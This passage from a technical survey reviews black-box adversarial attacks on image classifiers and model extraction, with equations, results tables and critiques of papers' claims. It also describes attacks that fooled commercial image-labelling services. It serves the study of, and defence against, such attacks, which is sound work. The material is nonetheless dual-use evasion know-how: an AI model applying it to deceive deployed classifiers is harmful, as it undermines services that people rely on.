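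NES (natural evolution strategies), which Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues brought to black-box attacks in 2018, changes all the values at once. Let $S(x)$ be a score the attacker wants to raise, such as the log-probability of a wrong class. The attacker draws $q$ random noise images $u_k$, adds and subtracts a small multiple $\eta$ of each, and computes

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2q\eta} \sum_{k=1}^{q} \big[S(x + \eta u_k) - S(x - \eta u_k)\big]\, u_k$$

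Each bracket, divided by $2\eta$, is the slope of the score along $u_k$. Noise images that raise the score get a positive weight and those that lower it get a negative one, so the average points roughly along the gradient. The estimate takes $2q$ queries, whatever the size of the image.

An estimate from random directions is much noisier than a full gradient, but it makes better use of a small query budget. Suppose the attacker spends 100 queries on one step for an image with 268,203 values, none of which may move by more than $\varepsilon$. Finite differences give 50 exact derivatives, and moving those 50 values raises the score by about 50/268,203, or 0.02%, of the rise from the full gradient. With 50 random directions, the attacker can move every value, slightly more often the right way than the wrong way. If the derivatives are roughly normally distributed, the expected rise is $\sqrt{50/268{,}203}$,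 or 1.4%, of the rise from the full gradient, about 73 times as much as with finite differences. The advantage comes from limiting each value separately. If the attacker limited the Euclidean length of the change instead, both methods would reach 1.4%.

An attacker doesn't need an accurate gradient. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which recovering the signs of the largest 20 to 30% of the derivatives was enough to fool the model on more than 70% of images.

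The Square Attack of 2020 uses random search instead of estimating a gradient. It picks a random square in the image, shifts all the pixels in it by $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ in each colour, and keeps the change if the score improves. An NES attacker with $q = 50$ makes 100 queries before changing the image once, whereas every query in the Square Attack tests a change it can keep. The method relies on image classifiers being sensitive to square patches of colour, and on the most damaging changes often pushing pixels to the limit.

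Maho and colleagues say the best score-based attacks of 2020 needed fewer than a thousand queries per ImageNet image. Chen and colleagues say such attacks can still take thousands, and the number depends heavily on the victim model and on how much the attacker may change the image.

### Finding the boundary from labels

A label alone doesn't show which small changes would bring an image closer to being misclassified, so decision-based attacks usually start with an image that the victim already misclassifies, such as the original under heavy noise, and move it towards the original while keeping it misclassified. The Boundary Attack of 2018 does this by a random walk. It takes a small random step that stays about the same distance from the original, then a small step towards the original, and keeps the result if the victim still misclassifies it. This early attack took around a million queries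 per image.

HopSkipJump (2020) uses its queries to choose a direction. It repeats three steps:

1. A binary search between the misclassified image and the original finds a point $x_b$ on the boundary between the two classes.
2. The attacker adds $q$ small random perturbations $u_k$ to $x_b$ and checks which side of the boundary each one lands on. The average of the perturbations, counted positively if the victim gets the result wrong and negatively if it doesn't, approximates the direction perpendicular to the boundary.
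3. The attacker moves the image in that direction, further into the misclassified region, and returns to step 1.

Using labels instead of exact slopes loses little information in step 2. If the boundary is flat at this scale and $x_b$ lies exactly on it, the cosine of the angle between the estimated and true directions is about $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or 80%, of its value with the same number of exact slopes. Much of the extra querying that labels require is probably for reaching the boundary and returning to it after every move.

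Maho and colleagues trace these ideas to research from 1997 onwards on removing watermarks from images, in which the attacker has a sealed detector that shows only whether the watermark is present. They describe HopSkipJump as very similar to a watermark attack from 2006. Two successors to HopSkipJump, QEBA and GeoDA (both 2020), estimate the direction only among smooth, low-frequency patterns. This reduces the number of dimensions and makes the estimate more accurate, but the closest adversarial example may lie outside those patterns.

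### SurFree's search over an angle

All three of these attacks stop improving the image while they estimate a direction. In the HopSkipJump runs that Maho and colleagues used for comparison, the $j$-th estimate takes $10\sqrt{j}$ or $100\sqrt{j}$ queries. With the larger setting, the first five estimates take 838 queries, so an attacker with a budget of 1,000 gets five updates. With the smaller setting, the attacker gets about 27, each in a less accurate direction. A graph of distortion (the Euclidean length of the change) against queries therefore shows plateaus separated by drops. Earlier papers plotted distortion against the number of updates, which hides the plateaus.

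The two settings converged at about the same speed, since estimates that used fewer queries gave smaller improvements but more of them. Maho and colleagues concluded that the number of queries spent on estimation could be cut to zero.

SurFree needs the original image $x_o$ and a boundary point $x_b$ at distance $d$ from it. Let $u$ be the direction from $x_o$ to $x_b$, and let $v$ be a random direction at right angles to $u$. The attack tests points of the form

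$$z(\theta) = x_o + d\cos\theta\,(\cos\theta\, u + \sin\theta\, v)$$

At $\theta = 0$ this is the boundary point $x_b$, and at 90° it is the original image $x_o$. In between, the point moves along a semicircle whose diameter is the line from $x_o$ to $x_b$. Maho and colleagues assume that the boundary is flat nearby, so that it cuts the plane of $u$ and $v$ in a straight line through $x_b$. The point on that line closest to $x_o$ is the foot of the perpendicular from $x_o$, which lies on the semicircle by Thales' theorem. Points before it on the semicircle fool the victim and points after it don't, so a binary search over $\theta$ can find it.

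The attack first tries angles of 30°, −30°, 20°, −20°, 10° and −10° until one fools the victim, then refines that angle with at most ten more queries. If all six fail, it discards $v$, makes the angles slightly smaller and draws another direction. Stopping at an angle $\theta$ shortens the change by a fraction $1 - \cos\theta$, which is 13% at 30° and 1.5% at 10°. If the boundary were perfectly flat, working through a full set of perpendicular directions would produce the smallest possible change.

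The geometry also explains why SurFree should start fast and then slow down. If $N$ is the direction perpendicular to the boundary, the best angle $\psi$ satisfies

$$\tan\psi = \frac{N \cdot v}{N \cdot u}$$

When a search starts from random noise, $u$ is nearly at right angles to $N$. The products $N \cdot u$ and $N \cdot v$ are then both small, and their ratio can be large. As the search approaches the closest boundary point, $N \cdot u$ approaches 1, but $N \cdot v$ for a random $v$ stays around 0.003 on a 224 × 224 pixel image. The best angle therefore shrinks to a fraction of a degree.

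Maho and colleagues tested this on 350 ImageNet images, with ResNet-18 (a standard convolutional network) as the victim and the same starting point for every attack. The table gives the share of images for which each attack reduced the distortion to a target within a fixed number of queries. On these images, a distortion of 10 typically changes a pixel value by 2.6% of the range from black to white.

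| Distortion at most | Queries | HopSkipJump | GeoDA | QEBA | SurFree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 500 | 56% | 79% | 71% | 90% |
| 10 | 500 | 13% | 25% | 32% | 44% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 23% | 52% | 46% | 57% |
| 10 | 2,000 | 40% | 70% | 69% | 73% |
| 5 | 500 | 7% | 14% | 17% | 23% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 9% | 21% | 30% | 31% |
| 5 | 2,000 | 13% | 39% | 47% | 50% |

SurFree leads everywhere in the table, but its margin over the best rival mostly shrinks as the number of queries grows. QEBA overtakes it at around 3,750 queries. After 10,000 queries, the mean distortion was 2.09 for QEBA, 2.72 for SurFree, 3.48 for HopSkipJump and 4.63 for GeoDA. The plateaus are real, but estimating a direction is worthwhile for an attacker who can make several thousand queries.

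Part of SurFree's lead comes from how it chooses random directions. It draws them from the frequency patterns of 8 × 8 pixel blocks that JPEG compression uses, and strengthens those that resemble patterns in the original image. With these directions, its mean distortion after 1,000 queries was 10.22, compared with 17.20 for random directions in raw pixels and 15.35 for whole-image frequencies. HopSkipJump worked on raw pixels, and QEBA and GeoDA on whole-image frequencies. When SurFree also used whole-image frequencies, it led for only about 800 queries. The comparison therefore reflects both SurFree's geometry and its choice of patterns, and QEBA might also improve with block patterns.

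### A better starting direction

Later label-only attacks often search a smaller set of changes. RayS (2020) moves every pixel value by the same amount $r$ and decides only whether each value goes up or down, so a direction is a list of plus and minus signs. It flips the signs of a large block, keeps the flip if the victim now makes a mistake at a smaller $r$, and then repeats with smaller blocks. Guessing the whole list at random would be impractical, because even for a small CIFAR-10 image, only about one random list in 67 million would have a cosine of 0.1 or more with the gradient. ADBA (2025) saves queries by comparing two flips directly instead of measuring the distance to the boundary for each.

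Both begin with a list of plus signs, which brightens the whole image. Liu and colleagues' DPAttack begins with the signs of noise whose strength at each frequency matches the variation in the original image. On ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, the boundary lay at an average $r$ of 0.078 in this direction and 0.363 in the direction of ordinary random noise. DPAttack then flips whole runs of equal signs, which reduces about 150,000 separate values to between 6,000 and 20,000 groups.

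Liu and colleagues tested it on ResNet-50 with ImageNet and on a version of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, using photographs of everyday objects. The attack could change each pixel value by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and any wrong label counted as a success.

| Queries allowed | ResNet-50: HopSkipJump | ResNet-50: ADBA | ResNet-50: DPAttack | CLIP: ADBA | CLIP: DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
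| 50 | 6.0% | 22.5% | 55.0% | 7.5% | 39.5% |
| 100 | 15.0% | 49.5% | 66.0% | 20.5% | 50.0% |
| 500 | 20.5% | 87.5% | 92.0% | 49.5% | 67.5% |
| 1,000 | 20.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% | 61.0% | 78.5% |
| 3,000 | 23.0% | 99.0% | 100.0% | 82.5% | 88.5% |

Each percentage comes from 200 images, so differences of a few points mean little. HopSkipJump's success rate on ResNet-50, for example, fell from 20.0% with 300 queries to 16.5% with 400, though extra queries alone shouldn't lower it. The 32.5-point gap between DPAttack and ADBA at 50 queries is far too large to be noise, but it shrinks to four points by 1,000 queries. Against adversarially trained ImageNet models, DPAttack succeeded on 48.5% of images within 1,000 queries and ADBA on 45.0%.

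The attack also worked on commercial image-labelling services that customers use, unlike the models that Papernot and colleagues had commissioned. With the same limit of 0.05, DPAttack succeeded on all the test images sent to Google and Imagga, 90% of those sent to Baidu and 75% of those sent to Tencent. It needed about 20 queries per success. ADBA's success rates on the four services, in the same order, were 53%, 83%, 65% and 33%. Liu and colleagues report the number of queries but not the time taken. Flipping signs should take very little computing, so most of the attacker's time would go on waiting for answers.

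DPAttack uses no pretrained model during an attack, but its starting direction assumes that classifiers are most sensitive at the frequencies where ordinary images vary most. The evidence for this assumption is mixed. Liu and colleagues compared sensitivity with image variation across frequencies, separately for brightness and two colour channels. For ResNet-50, the correlations were above 0.9 in the colour channels and 0.03 in brightness, the channel to which the models were most sensitive. The starting direction works on ResNet-50, but this assumption doesn't fully explain why.

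The block size for the frequencies also matters, and the figures in the table include about 15 queries per image to choose it. A version with a fixed block size skips these queries. It fooled ResNet-50 on 37.0% of images within ten queries, but Liu and colleagues chose that size because it had a high average success rate in their tests. A real attacker would first have to test sizes on other images.

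### Forcing a chosen label

A targeted attack must make the victim return one particular wrong label, which is much harder than making it return any wrong label. RayS, for example, didn't succeed on a single ImageNet image within 5,000 queries when *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested it on this task. The paper argues that most of the difficulty lies in finding any direction that reaches the target class.

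GuidedRay takes a real image of the target class and records whether each pixel value is higher or lower than in the original. These signs give a direction in which to change the original. That direction reached the target class for 10.1% of ImageNet images, compared with 0.5% when the reference image came from a different class. To get more candidate directions, GuidedRay rotates, crops or recolours the reference image, or adds noise to it. It tests each candidate with one query, moving every pixel value by the root-mean-square difference between the original and the altered reference. If the victim returns the target label, GuidedRay continues with RayS's block flipping. Otherwise, it discards the candidate, even though the direction might have worked at another distance.

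The victims were ResNet-50 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small images in 10 and 100 classes) and DenseNet-121 for ImageNet, with 1,000 images each. Each cell gives GuidedRay's success rate, then that of the best of five other label-only attacks.

| Victim's dataset | Largest change per value | 500 queries | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 14.4% / 5.2% | 31.3% / 14.1% | 81.0% / 69.5% |
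| CIFAR-100 | 0.03 | 2.3% / 0.5% | 5.3% / 1.8% | 30.4% / 26.1% |
| ImageNet | 0.2 | 17.1% / 15.0% | 24.6% / 18.3% | 40.2% / 35.5% |

On ImageNet, the attack failed on most images even when allowed a very visible change of up to a fifth of the range. On two CIFAR-10 models hardened by adversarial training, GuidedRay reached 5.7% after 5,000 queries, and no rival in that test exceeded 1.3%. Like Liu and colleagues, Yuan and colleagues measure efficiency in queries, not running time.

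GuidedRay trains no surrogate and uses no pretrained one, but it depends on the reference images. Increasing their number from one to 30 raised its success rate on ImageNet after 5,000 queries from 40.2% to 77.4%. Such images are easy to find for common objects, but may not be for a class whose examples only the victim's owner holds. Yuan and colleagues did not compare GuidedRay with attacks that use a pretrained surrogate to guide their queries, so their results don't show whether such a surrogate would have saved more queries.

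### Searching inside a diffusion model

Chen and colleagues return to score-based attacks, but use Stable Diffusion instead of searching among pixel changes. Stable Diffusion is a pretrained model that generates images from text by removing noise in small steps. The attack takes the original image five steps back towards noise, then has the model restore it using the name of the original class as the text. Before the first step and after each of the five, the attack adjusts the model's internal representation of the image to raise the victim's score for a wrong class. Each of these six adjustments may use 60 or 120 queries, for a total of 360 or 720 per image.

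They tried six existing search methods for the adjustments. The best was closely related to NES but compares each random change with the unchanged image, so it needs about one query per direction instead of two. It reduced the average accuracy of the eleven ImageNet classifiers from 89.4% to 21.3% with 360 queries and to 12.1% with 720. The strongest transfer attack had reduced accuracy to 17.7%, so the direct attack needed more than 360 queries to beat it. With 360 queries, the Square Attack's method reduced accuracy to 37.7%, and a method that changes one coordinate at a time reduced it to 79.6%. This ranking fits the earlier arithmetic, in which changing every value at once makes better use of a small number of queries.

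Access to scores helped a lot in this setting. A version of HopSkipJump that ran inside the same diffusion model left ResNet-50 with 37.9% accuracy after 360 queries but 45.2% after 7,200. Its images lay right on the decision boundary, so many returned to their original class when Chen and colleagues saved them as ordinary 8-bit files, which rounds the pixel values. This happened more often as extra queries moved the images closer to the originals.

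On an Nvidia L40 graphics card with ResNet-50 as the victim, the attack took 10.3 seconds per image with 360 queries and 12.2 seconds with 720. The extra 360 queries added only 1.9 seconds, so most of the time goes on running the diffusion model. The strongest transfer attack took 82.9 seconds because it also uses a diffusion model and adapts it to each image. The fastest transfer attack took 0.09 seconds and left accuracy at 44.3%. In these tests the victim ran on the attacker's own hardware. If a remote service took a tenth of a second per answer, 720 queries in sequence would add 72 seconds.

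These success rates are not comparable with those of DPAttack or GuidedRay, because Chen and colleagues set no limit on how much the final pixel values may change. They measure image quality instead, and by most of their measures the results look closer to the originals than those of the transfer attacks. The pixel changes are still large, since the reported error corresponds to a Euclidean distortion of about 27 on a 224 × 224 pixel image. SurFree got the distortion below 30 for 90% of its images within 500 queries, using only labels, though it attacked a different victim and its changes look more like noise.

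Chen and colleagues describe the attack as working without a surrogate, and its basic form uses no stand-in classifier. A stronger variant queries the victim for its second most likely class and uses the diffusion model to steer the image towards that class. They argue that the difference between the diffusion model's predictions with and without a class name approximates a classifier's gradient. In this variant, the diffusion model serves as a pretrained surrogate. Steering contributes much less than the queries do. On its own it left ResNet-50 with 85.2% accuracy, and adding it to the search lowered accuracy from 20.8% to 14.2%.

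## Surrogates used to guide direct queries, 2019 to 2024

An adversarial example that fails to transfer from a surrogate may still have moved the image most of the way to the victim model's decision boundary. A direct attack can start from that example, or use the surrogate's gradient to choose which changes to try. It then uses the victim's outputs to correct for the surrogate's errors. This should take fewer queries than a search from scratch and be less likely to fail than a pure transfer attack.

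### Starting from a failed transfer

*Hybrid Batch Attacks* (Suya, Chi and colleagues, 2019) combines surrogate models with direct queries. The attacker holds several models trained for the victim's task and runs 100 steps of PGD against all of them at once, then queries the victim once to check whether the result fools it. If it doesn't, the attacker starts a score-based attack from the failed example instead of the original image, but still measures the permitted change from the original.

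They tried this with NES and with AutoZOOM, a successor to ZOO that uses random directions. The attacks on normally trained victim models targeted the least likely class. The table gives the total number of queries, including those used in failed attacks, divided by the number of successful attacks.

| Dataset | Transfer alone succeeds | Search method | Queries per success, original start | Queries per success, transferred start |
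|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 62.8% | AutoZOOM | 1,610 | 282 |
| MNIST | 62.8% | NES | 3,284 | 1,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 63.6% | AutoZOOM | 1,203 | 276 |
| CIFAR-10 | 63.6% | NES | 1,091 | 340 |
| ImageNet | 3.4% | AutoZOOM | 44,354 | 30,089 |
| ImageNet | 3.4% | NES | 18,797 | 14,430 |

On the two small datasets, much of the reduction in queries comes from images where the transferred example succeeds immediately, which takes one query. The better starting point also helps on the remaining images, where AutoZOOM's average on CIFAR-10 fell from 2,143 queries to 781. On ImageNet almost no examples succeeded immediately, so the better starting point accounts for nearly all of the 23% to 32% reduction.

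An attacker who needs only a few successes can save more queries by choosing which images to attack first. Against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, AutoZOOM used 26,336 queries to find ten more adversarial examples after the transfer stage when it attacked images in random order. It used 1,248 when it started with the images whose failed transfers had come closest to success, judging by the victim's scores. Those scores required no extra queries, because the attacker had already obtained them when testing the transfers.

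### Searching along the surrogate's gradient

Suya and colleagues also expected the surrogate's gradient to help direct the search. They dropped the idea after finding that the gradients of surrogate and victim models were almost at right angles on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

Even slight agreement can be valuable on large images, however. A gradient estimated from $q$ random directions has a cosine of about $\sqrt{q/D}$ with the true gradient, where $D$ is the number of pixel values and $q$ is much smaller than $D$. A surrogate gradient whose cosine with the victim's is $c$ is therefore worth about

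$$q = c^2 D$$

random directions. With $c = 0.05$, this is fewer than 8 directions for a CIFAR-10 image but about 670 for a colour image of 299 × 299 pixels, or 1,340 queries at two per direction.

P-RGF, an attack from 2019, uses this by tilting its random directions towards the surrogate's gradient:

$$u = \sqrt{\lambda}\, v + \sqrt{1-\lambda}\, w$$

Here $v$ is the surrogate's gradient scaled to length 1, $w$ is a random direction at right angles to it, and $\lambda$ sets how much the attacker relies on the surrogate. In the 2020 conference paper *Learning Black-Box Attackers with Transferable Priors and Query Feedback*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues compared this method with RGF, which omits the tilt toward $v$, using a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet as the surrogate. The average number of queries fell from 1,340 to 230 on ResNet-50, a close relative of the surrogate, but only from 1,314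 to 751 on Inception-V3 and from 823 to 686 on VGG-16.

*Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (Juuti, Atli and Asokan, 2019) uses surrogates for every step and queries the victim model only to check the result. The victim returns only its top label and a score. The attack, PRISM, starts from an image of the target class and moves it gradually towards the image the attacker wants to disguise. At each step, the combined gradient of about ten public models keeps the image in the target class. With the default settings, PRISM takes 90 steps before its first query. If the victim then returns a label other than the target, the attack keeps adjusting the image and querying. A variant computes each gradient from a random subset of the models.

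Juuti and colleagues tested this on 100 ImageNet images, changing each pixel value by at most 0.05. In the table, "surrogates only" means one ordinary transfer attempt followed by PRISM and its variant, with at most 1,000 queries. The last column adds NES, with up to 100,000 queries, for images on which these attacks failed. Each cell gives the success rate and the average number of queries per successful image.

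| Victim | NES only | Surrogates only | Surrogates, then NES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-V3 | 88%, 44,158 | 74%, 107 | 94%, 13,477 |
| ResNet-101 | 89%, 32,864 | 94%, 30 | 100%, 2,882 |
| VGG-16 | 94%, 28,875 | 91%, 37 | 97%, 3,497 |
| ResNet-152 | 91%, 34,689 | 98%, 28 | 100%, 1,419 |

The paper's claim of up to three orders of magnitude fewer queries comes from the middle column, whose averages leave out the images on which the surrogates failed, mostly the hard ones. Juuti and colleagues describe a trade-off between efficiency and effectiveness, since the methods that solve easy images fastest tend to fail on difficult ones. They recommend switching from one method to the next as the number of queries grows. Attackers who do this get the highest success rates, but they use only 3 to 24 times fewer queries than NES. Even this reduction may be overstated, because Juuti and colleagues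 chose the switching points using results from the same experiments.

PRISM also depends heavily on the number and type of surrogates. Its success rate rose from 2% to 7% of images with one surrogate, depending on the victim, to between 69% and 88% with ten. Adding VGG-11 to the set raised success against VGG-16 from 54% to 85%. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's architecture therefore benefits from collecting many different models.

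### Updating the surrogate during the attack

All of these attacks leave the surrogate unchanged, although each answer from the victim contains information that could improve it. Suya and colleagues tried retraining their local models on the answers. On MNIST, this reduced the number of queries AutoZOOM needed per success from 282 to 194. On CIFAR-10, it raised the number from 276 to 459, and the transfer rate fell from 65.6% to 19.7%. They suspect that a search produces poor training data because too many of the images are near-copies of each other.

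LeBA, the attack that Yang and colleagues propose, trains the surrogate to match how the victim's scores change between near-copies. It builds on SimBA, a direct attack that changes one pixel value at a time and keeps the change if it lowers a loss $J$, here the correct class's lead over its closest rival. LeBA uses the surrogate to choose the pixel. It picks one at random, with a probability proportional to the size of the surrogate's gradient there, and blurs the change over neighbouring pixels to get a pattern $\delta$. The update to the image $x$ is

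$$x \leftarrow x' \;\text{ if } J(x') < J(x), \qquad x' = \mathrm{clip}(x \pm 0.1\,\delta)$$

where "clip" shrinks the total change if its Euclidean length exceeds the limit. The attack tries the plus sign first, and the minus sign only if the plus sign fails.

For each test, LeBA stores the change $\Delta = x' - x$ and the victim's probabilities for the correct class before and after it, $P$ and $P'$. If $g_S$ is the gradient of the logarithm of the surrogate's probability for that class, then $g_S \cdot \Delta$ is the surrogate's prediction of how the log-probability will change. After every 24 stored results, training adjusts the surrogate's parameters to reduce

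$$\ell_B = \text{mean}\big[\,g_S \cdot \Delta - \gamma\,(\log P' - \log P)\,\big]^2$$

together with a second loss, the squared difference between the surrogate's and the victim's probabilities. The factor $\gamma$ allows for one model having steeper gradients overall. It starts at 3, and the attack re-estimates it as answers arrive.

Suppose that the victim gives the correct class a probability of 0.60. A round goes as follows:

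1. The attacker takes ten gradient steps on the surrogate and submits the result. The probability falls to 0.50 and the loss falls too, so the attacker keeps the new image.
2. The attacker picks a pixel where the surrogate's gradient is large and adds the blurred pattern. The victim returns 0.52, so the attacker rejects the change but stores the result.
3. Subtracting the pattern gives 0.47. The loss falls, and the attacker keeps this image.
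4. The surrogate had predicted changes of +0.30 and −0.30 in log-probability. The real changes were +0.039 and −0.062, or +0.118 and −0.186 after multiplying by 3. Once enough results have accumulated, training therefore flattens the surrogate's gradient at this pixel, which makes later rounds less likely to choose it.

The attack repeats steps 2 and 3 with other pixels, and returns to step 1 every 20 iterations.

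Yang and colleagues measured what each part contributes on 1,000 ImageNet images, counting any wrong label as a success. The table gives the average number of queries per successfully attacked image.

| Attack | Inception-V3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA with blurred patterns, no surrogate | 875 | 874 | 423 |
| Surrogate chooses the pixels | 725 | 717 | 366 |
| Transfer steps added | 296 | 187 | 166 |
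| Surrogate updated as well (LeBA) | 244 | 179 | 146 |
| Square Attack, no surrogate | 352 | 401 | 142 |

The transfer steps save by far the most queries. Updating the surrogate saves a further 5% to 18%, and on VGG-16 the complete attack does no better than the Square Attack. The averages exclude failed attacks. On Inception-ResNet-V2, a harder victim, LeBA averaged 514 queries but failed on 3.4% of images. Counting each failure as the full 10,000 queries raises the average to about 837.

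The improved surrogate remains useful for other images. After training on the first 1,000 images, it reduced the average number of queries on 1,000 new images from 183 to 151 for Inception-V3, but only from 99 to 96 for VGG-16.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Query Attack by Multi-Identity Surrogates*, use surrogates to reject poor queries as well as to propose good ones. For each image, their attack, QueryNet, makes candidates from the gradients of several surrogates and from two versions of the Square Attack. It then submits only the candidate $x_i$ with the lowest value of

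$$\sum_j w_j\, L(S_j(x_i), y)$$

where $L$ is the lead of the correct class $y$ over its closest rival according to surrogate $S_j$, and $w_j$ is a weight that depends on how reliable that surrogate has been.

QueryNet's surrogates start untrained and learn from the victim's outputs on all the attacked images together. Training adjusts their architecture as well as their parameters. On a CIFAR-10 victim with a Euclidean limit of 3, QueryNet averaged 9.5 queries per image, compared with 70 for the Square Attack. But the attack covered about 9,600 images, so the surrogates had roughly 91,000 outputs to learn from by the end. Someone attacking only ten images could not expect an average nearly as low.

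The proportion of queries saved also shrinks when the attacker must keep changes small. With a limit of 16/255 per pixel value, QueryNet needed 16 queries and the Square Attack needed 53. At 4/255, QueryNet needed 1,103 and the Square Attack 1,372. Attacking the whole set at 8/255 took only 3.9 hours of graphics-card time, or 1.4 seconds per image.

### One simulator for many victims

Ma, Chen and Yong (2020), in *Simulating Unknown Target Models for Query-Efficient Black-box Attacks*, train a surrogate, the Simulator, before the attacker has a target model. They train it to imitate known networks, 14 for the CIFAR datasets and 16 for TinyImageNet (a smaller version of ImageNet). The Simulator can then learn to imitate an unfamiliar classifier from a few of that classifier's outputs.

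Each practice task is a recording of a direct attack on one image and one known network. The attack is Bandits, a successor to NES that carries its gradient estimate over from one step to the next and sends two queries per step. The Simulator starts with parameters $\theta$ and trains for 12 steps on the first 50 pairs of queries, distilling the known network by matching its logits. This gives adapted parameters $\theta'_k$ for task $k$. The error $L_k$ on the next 50 pairs then shows how well the imitation holds up later in the attack. Averaging over $K = 30$ tasks gives the update

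$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{0.001}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla_\theta L_k(\theta'_k)$$

This changes the starting point $\theta$ so that 12 steps of adaptation lead to a better imitation, an approach known as meta-learning.

When attacking a real victim model, Bandits queries the victim in each of the first ten steps and in every fifth step after that. It queries the Simulator in the other steps. The attack regularly retrains the Simulator on the victim's ten most recent pairs of outputs. A run of 100 steps takes 56 queries to the victim instead of 200.

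On four CIFAR-10 victim models, with perturbations limited to a Euclidean norm of 4.6, Bandits averaged 66 to 151 queries and the Simulator Attack averaged 34 to 92. Both attacks always succeeded. The Simulator Attack paper's results show a reduction by a factor of about two, although the abstract describes it as several orders of magnitude. On PyramidNet-272, where the Simulator Attack averaged 92 queries, P-RGF needed 64 with a single ordinary surrogate.

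Training each Simulator took 72 hours on an Nvidia V100 graphics card and required recordings of 30,000 tasks with 200 answers each, or six million answers from the attacker's own networks. Ma and colleagues tested the effect of this training by replacing the Simulator with other networks in attacks on PyramidNet-272. An untrained network needed 105 queries, one trained without meta-learning 102, and the full Simulator 92. Bandits needed 151, so most of the reduction required no advance training. Bandits keeps moving the image along its running gradient estimate even when the latest answers are poor, which probably explains why an untrained network was good enough on easy images. Training may matter more on hard images, since with it the largest number of queries for any image fell from 1,470 to 834.

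### Victims that return only labels

Most of these methods need the victim's scores. *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack* (Park, Miller and McLaughlin, 2024) adapts the idea to victims that return only a label. Its attack, SQBA, follows the surrogate's gradient to a first misclassified image, then uses a binary search to move that image back to the victim's decision boundary.

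From there, the attack needs directions that lead along the boundary and closer to the original image. The surrogate's gradient at the original helps little because it points along the change already made. SQBA therefore computes gradients at several points between the original and the current image, and uses queries to find which gradient allows the smallest change. When this stops making progress, SQBA switches to HopSkipJump's method of estimating a direction.

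The table compares SQBA, using the better of two surrogates, with the best of four other label-only attacks. An attack succeeds if the model gives the altered image any wrong label and the Euclidean length of the change is at most 10% of the image's.

| Victim | 100 queries: best rival | 100 queries: SQBA | 1,000 queries: best rival | 1,000 queries: SQBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 8.5% | 38.4% | 60.5% | 82.0% |
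| MobileNet-V2, CIFAR-10 | 26.8% | 72.0% | 85.6% | 97.6% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 11.4% | 65.5% | 40.8% | 80.9% |
| EfficientNet-b3, ImageNet | 5.5% | 33.8% | 24.6% | 55.2% |

SQBA's surrogate helps most when queries are scarce. The comparison with other attacks left out SurFree, QEBA and GeoDA, all of which beat HopSkipJump at 500 and 1,000 queries in tests by Maho and colleagues. It did include a version of the Boundary Attack that also used a surrogate, but that attack started from random noise, so it is unclear how much of SQBA's lead comes from its better starting point.

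### What the savings assume

Nearly all of these query counts exclude the work of obtaining a trained surrogate. For an ImageNet classifier, this takes almost no work because anyone can download models trained on the same images and classes. For a victim model with its own classes, the attacker may have to collect labelled data or query the victim for labels, and the overall saving then depends on how many inputs are attacked using the same surrogate.

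QueryNet gives the best measure of how much prior training contributes, because Chen, Huang and colleagues also ran it with surrogates already trained on ImageNet. With a Euclidean limit of 5, the average numbers of queries were:

| Victim | Square Attack | QueryNet, untrained surrogates | QueryNet, pretrained surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-V3 | 529 | 519 | 264 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 631 | 482 | 196 |
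| MNASNet | 443 | 280 | 125 |

Between half and nearly all of the saving disappears without pretraining. The test is somewhat unfair to the surrogates that weren't pretrained, because they had only 1,000 images to learn from and were trained only once to save computing time.

If the victim has had adversarial training, a surrogate needs more than similar training data. In the tests by Suya and colleagues, normally trained surrogates saved less than 4% of queries against such a victim on CIFAR-10. Adversarially trained surrogates saved 21% to 32%, but were much less useful against normal victims. None of the 31 combinations of five surrogates transferred well to both kinds of victim. SQBA's advantage over HopSkipJump also shrank on adversarially trained victims. With 1,000 queries, SQBA succeeded on 22.5% and 31.9% of images, compared with 22.1% and 27.6% for HopSkipJump.

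Some of the low query counts also depend on sending images as 32-bit numbers, while real services generally require rounding to 8 bits. When Chen, Huang and colleagues reran LeBA on ResNet-50 with 8-bit images, its average query count rose from 121 to 539, and the victim's remaining accuracy rose from 1.1% to 11.9%.

Juuti and colleagues tested their method under more realistic conditions on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service with private training data and different labels from the surrogates'. They disguised a photograph of two skiers as a dog-like animal, changing each pixel value by at most 0.1. This took about 500 queries on average and cost roughly $0.60. By their estimate, an earlier NES attack on the same photograph took about 20,000 queries, or $26 at the same prices. The comparison covers only one photograph, and Google had changed the service in between, so the fortyfold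 saving is approximate. The test still shows that surrogates trained on public data can help against a private model. PRISM had needed far fewer queries for the ImageNet victims it fooled, with medians of 8 to 11.

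## Distilling a victim without its training data, 2020 to 2026

A surrogate learns only from the inputs the attacker sends to the victim, and it learns best when those inputs resemble the victim's training data. Photographs of everyday objects are easy to find, but the most valuable models are often trained on data that nobody else has.

In *Data-Free Model Extraction*, Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020) measured how much the choice of inputs matters. They distilled a victim CIFAR-10 classifier with 95.5% accuracy using images from other datasets.

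| Images sent to the victim | Surrogate's best accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, photographs from the same larger collection | 93.5% |
| SVHN, house numbers photographed from the street | 66.6% |
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 37.2% |

Truong and colleagues conclude that inputs must resemble the training data mainly when the task is complex. When the victim was an SVHN classifier, querying it with random noise was enough to train a surrogate with over 84% accuracy. For complex tasks, they suspect that extracting a model with well-matched data may take nearly as many resources as training one from scratch.

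*Model-Guardian* (2025) sorts extraction attacks by whether the attacker has a few real examples, only public images, or no data. An attacker with a few real examples can create more with methods such as Jacobian-based augmentation. One with no data can use data-free distillation, in which a generator network turns random noise into images, the victim labels them, and the surrogate learns to give the same answers.

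### A contest between generator and surrogate

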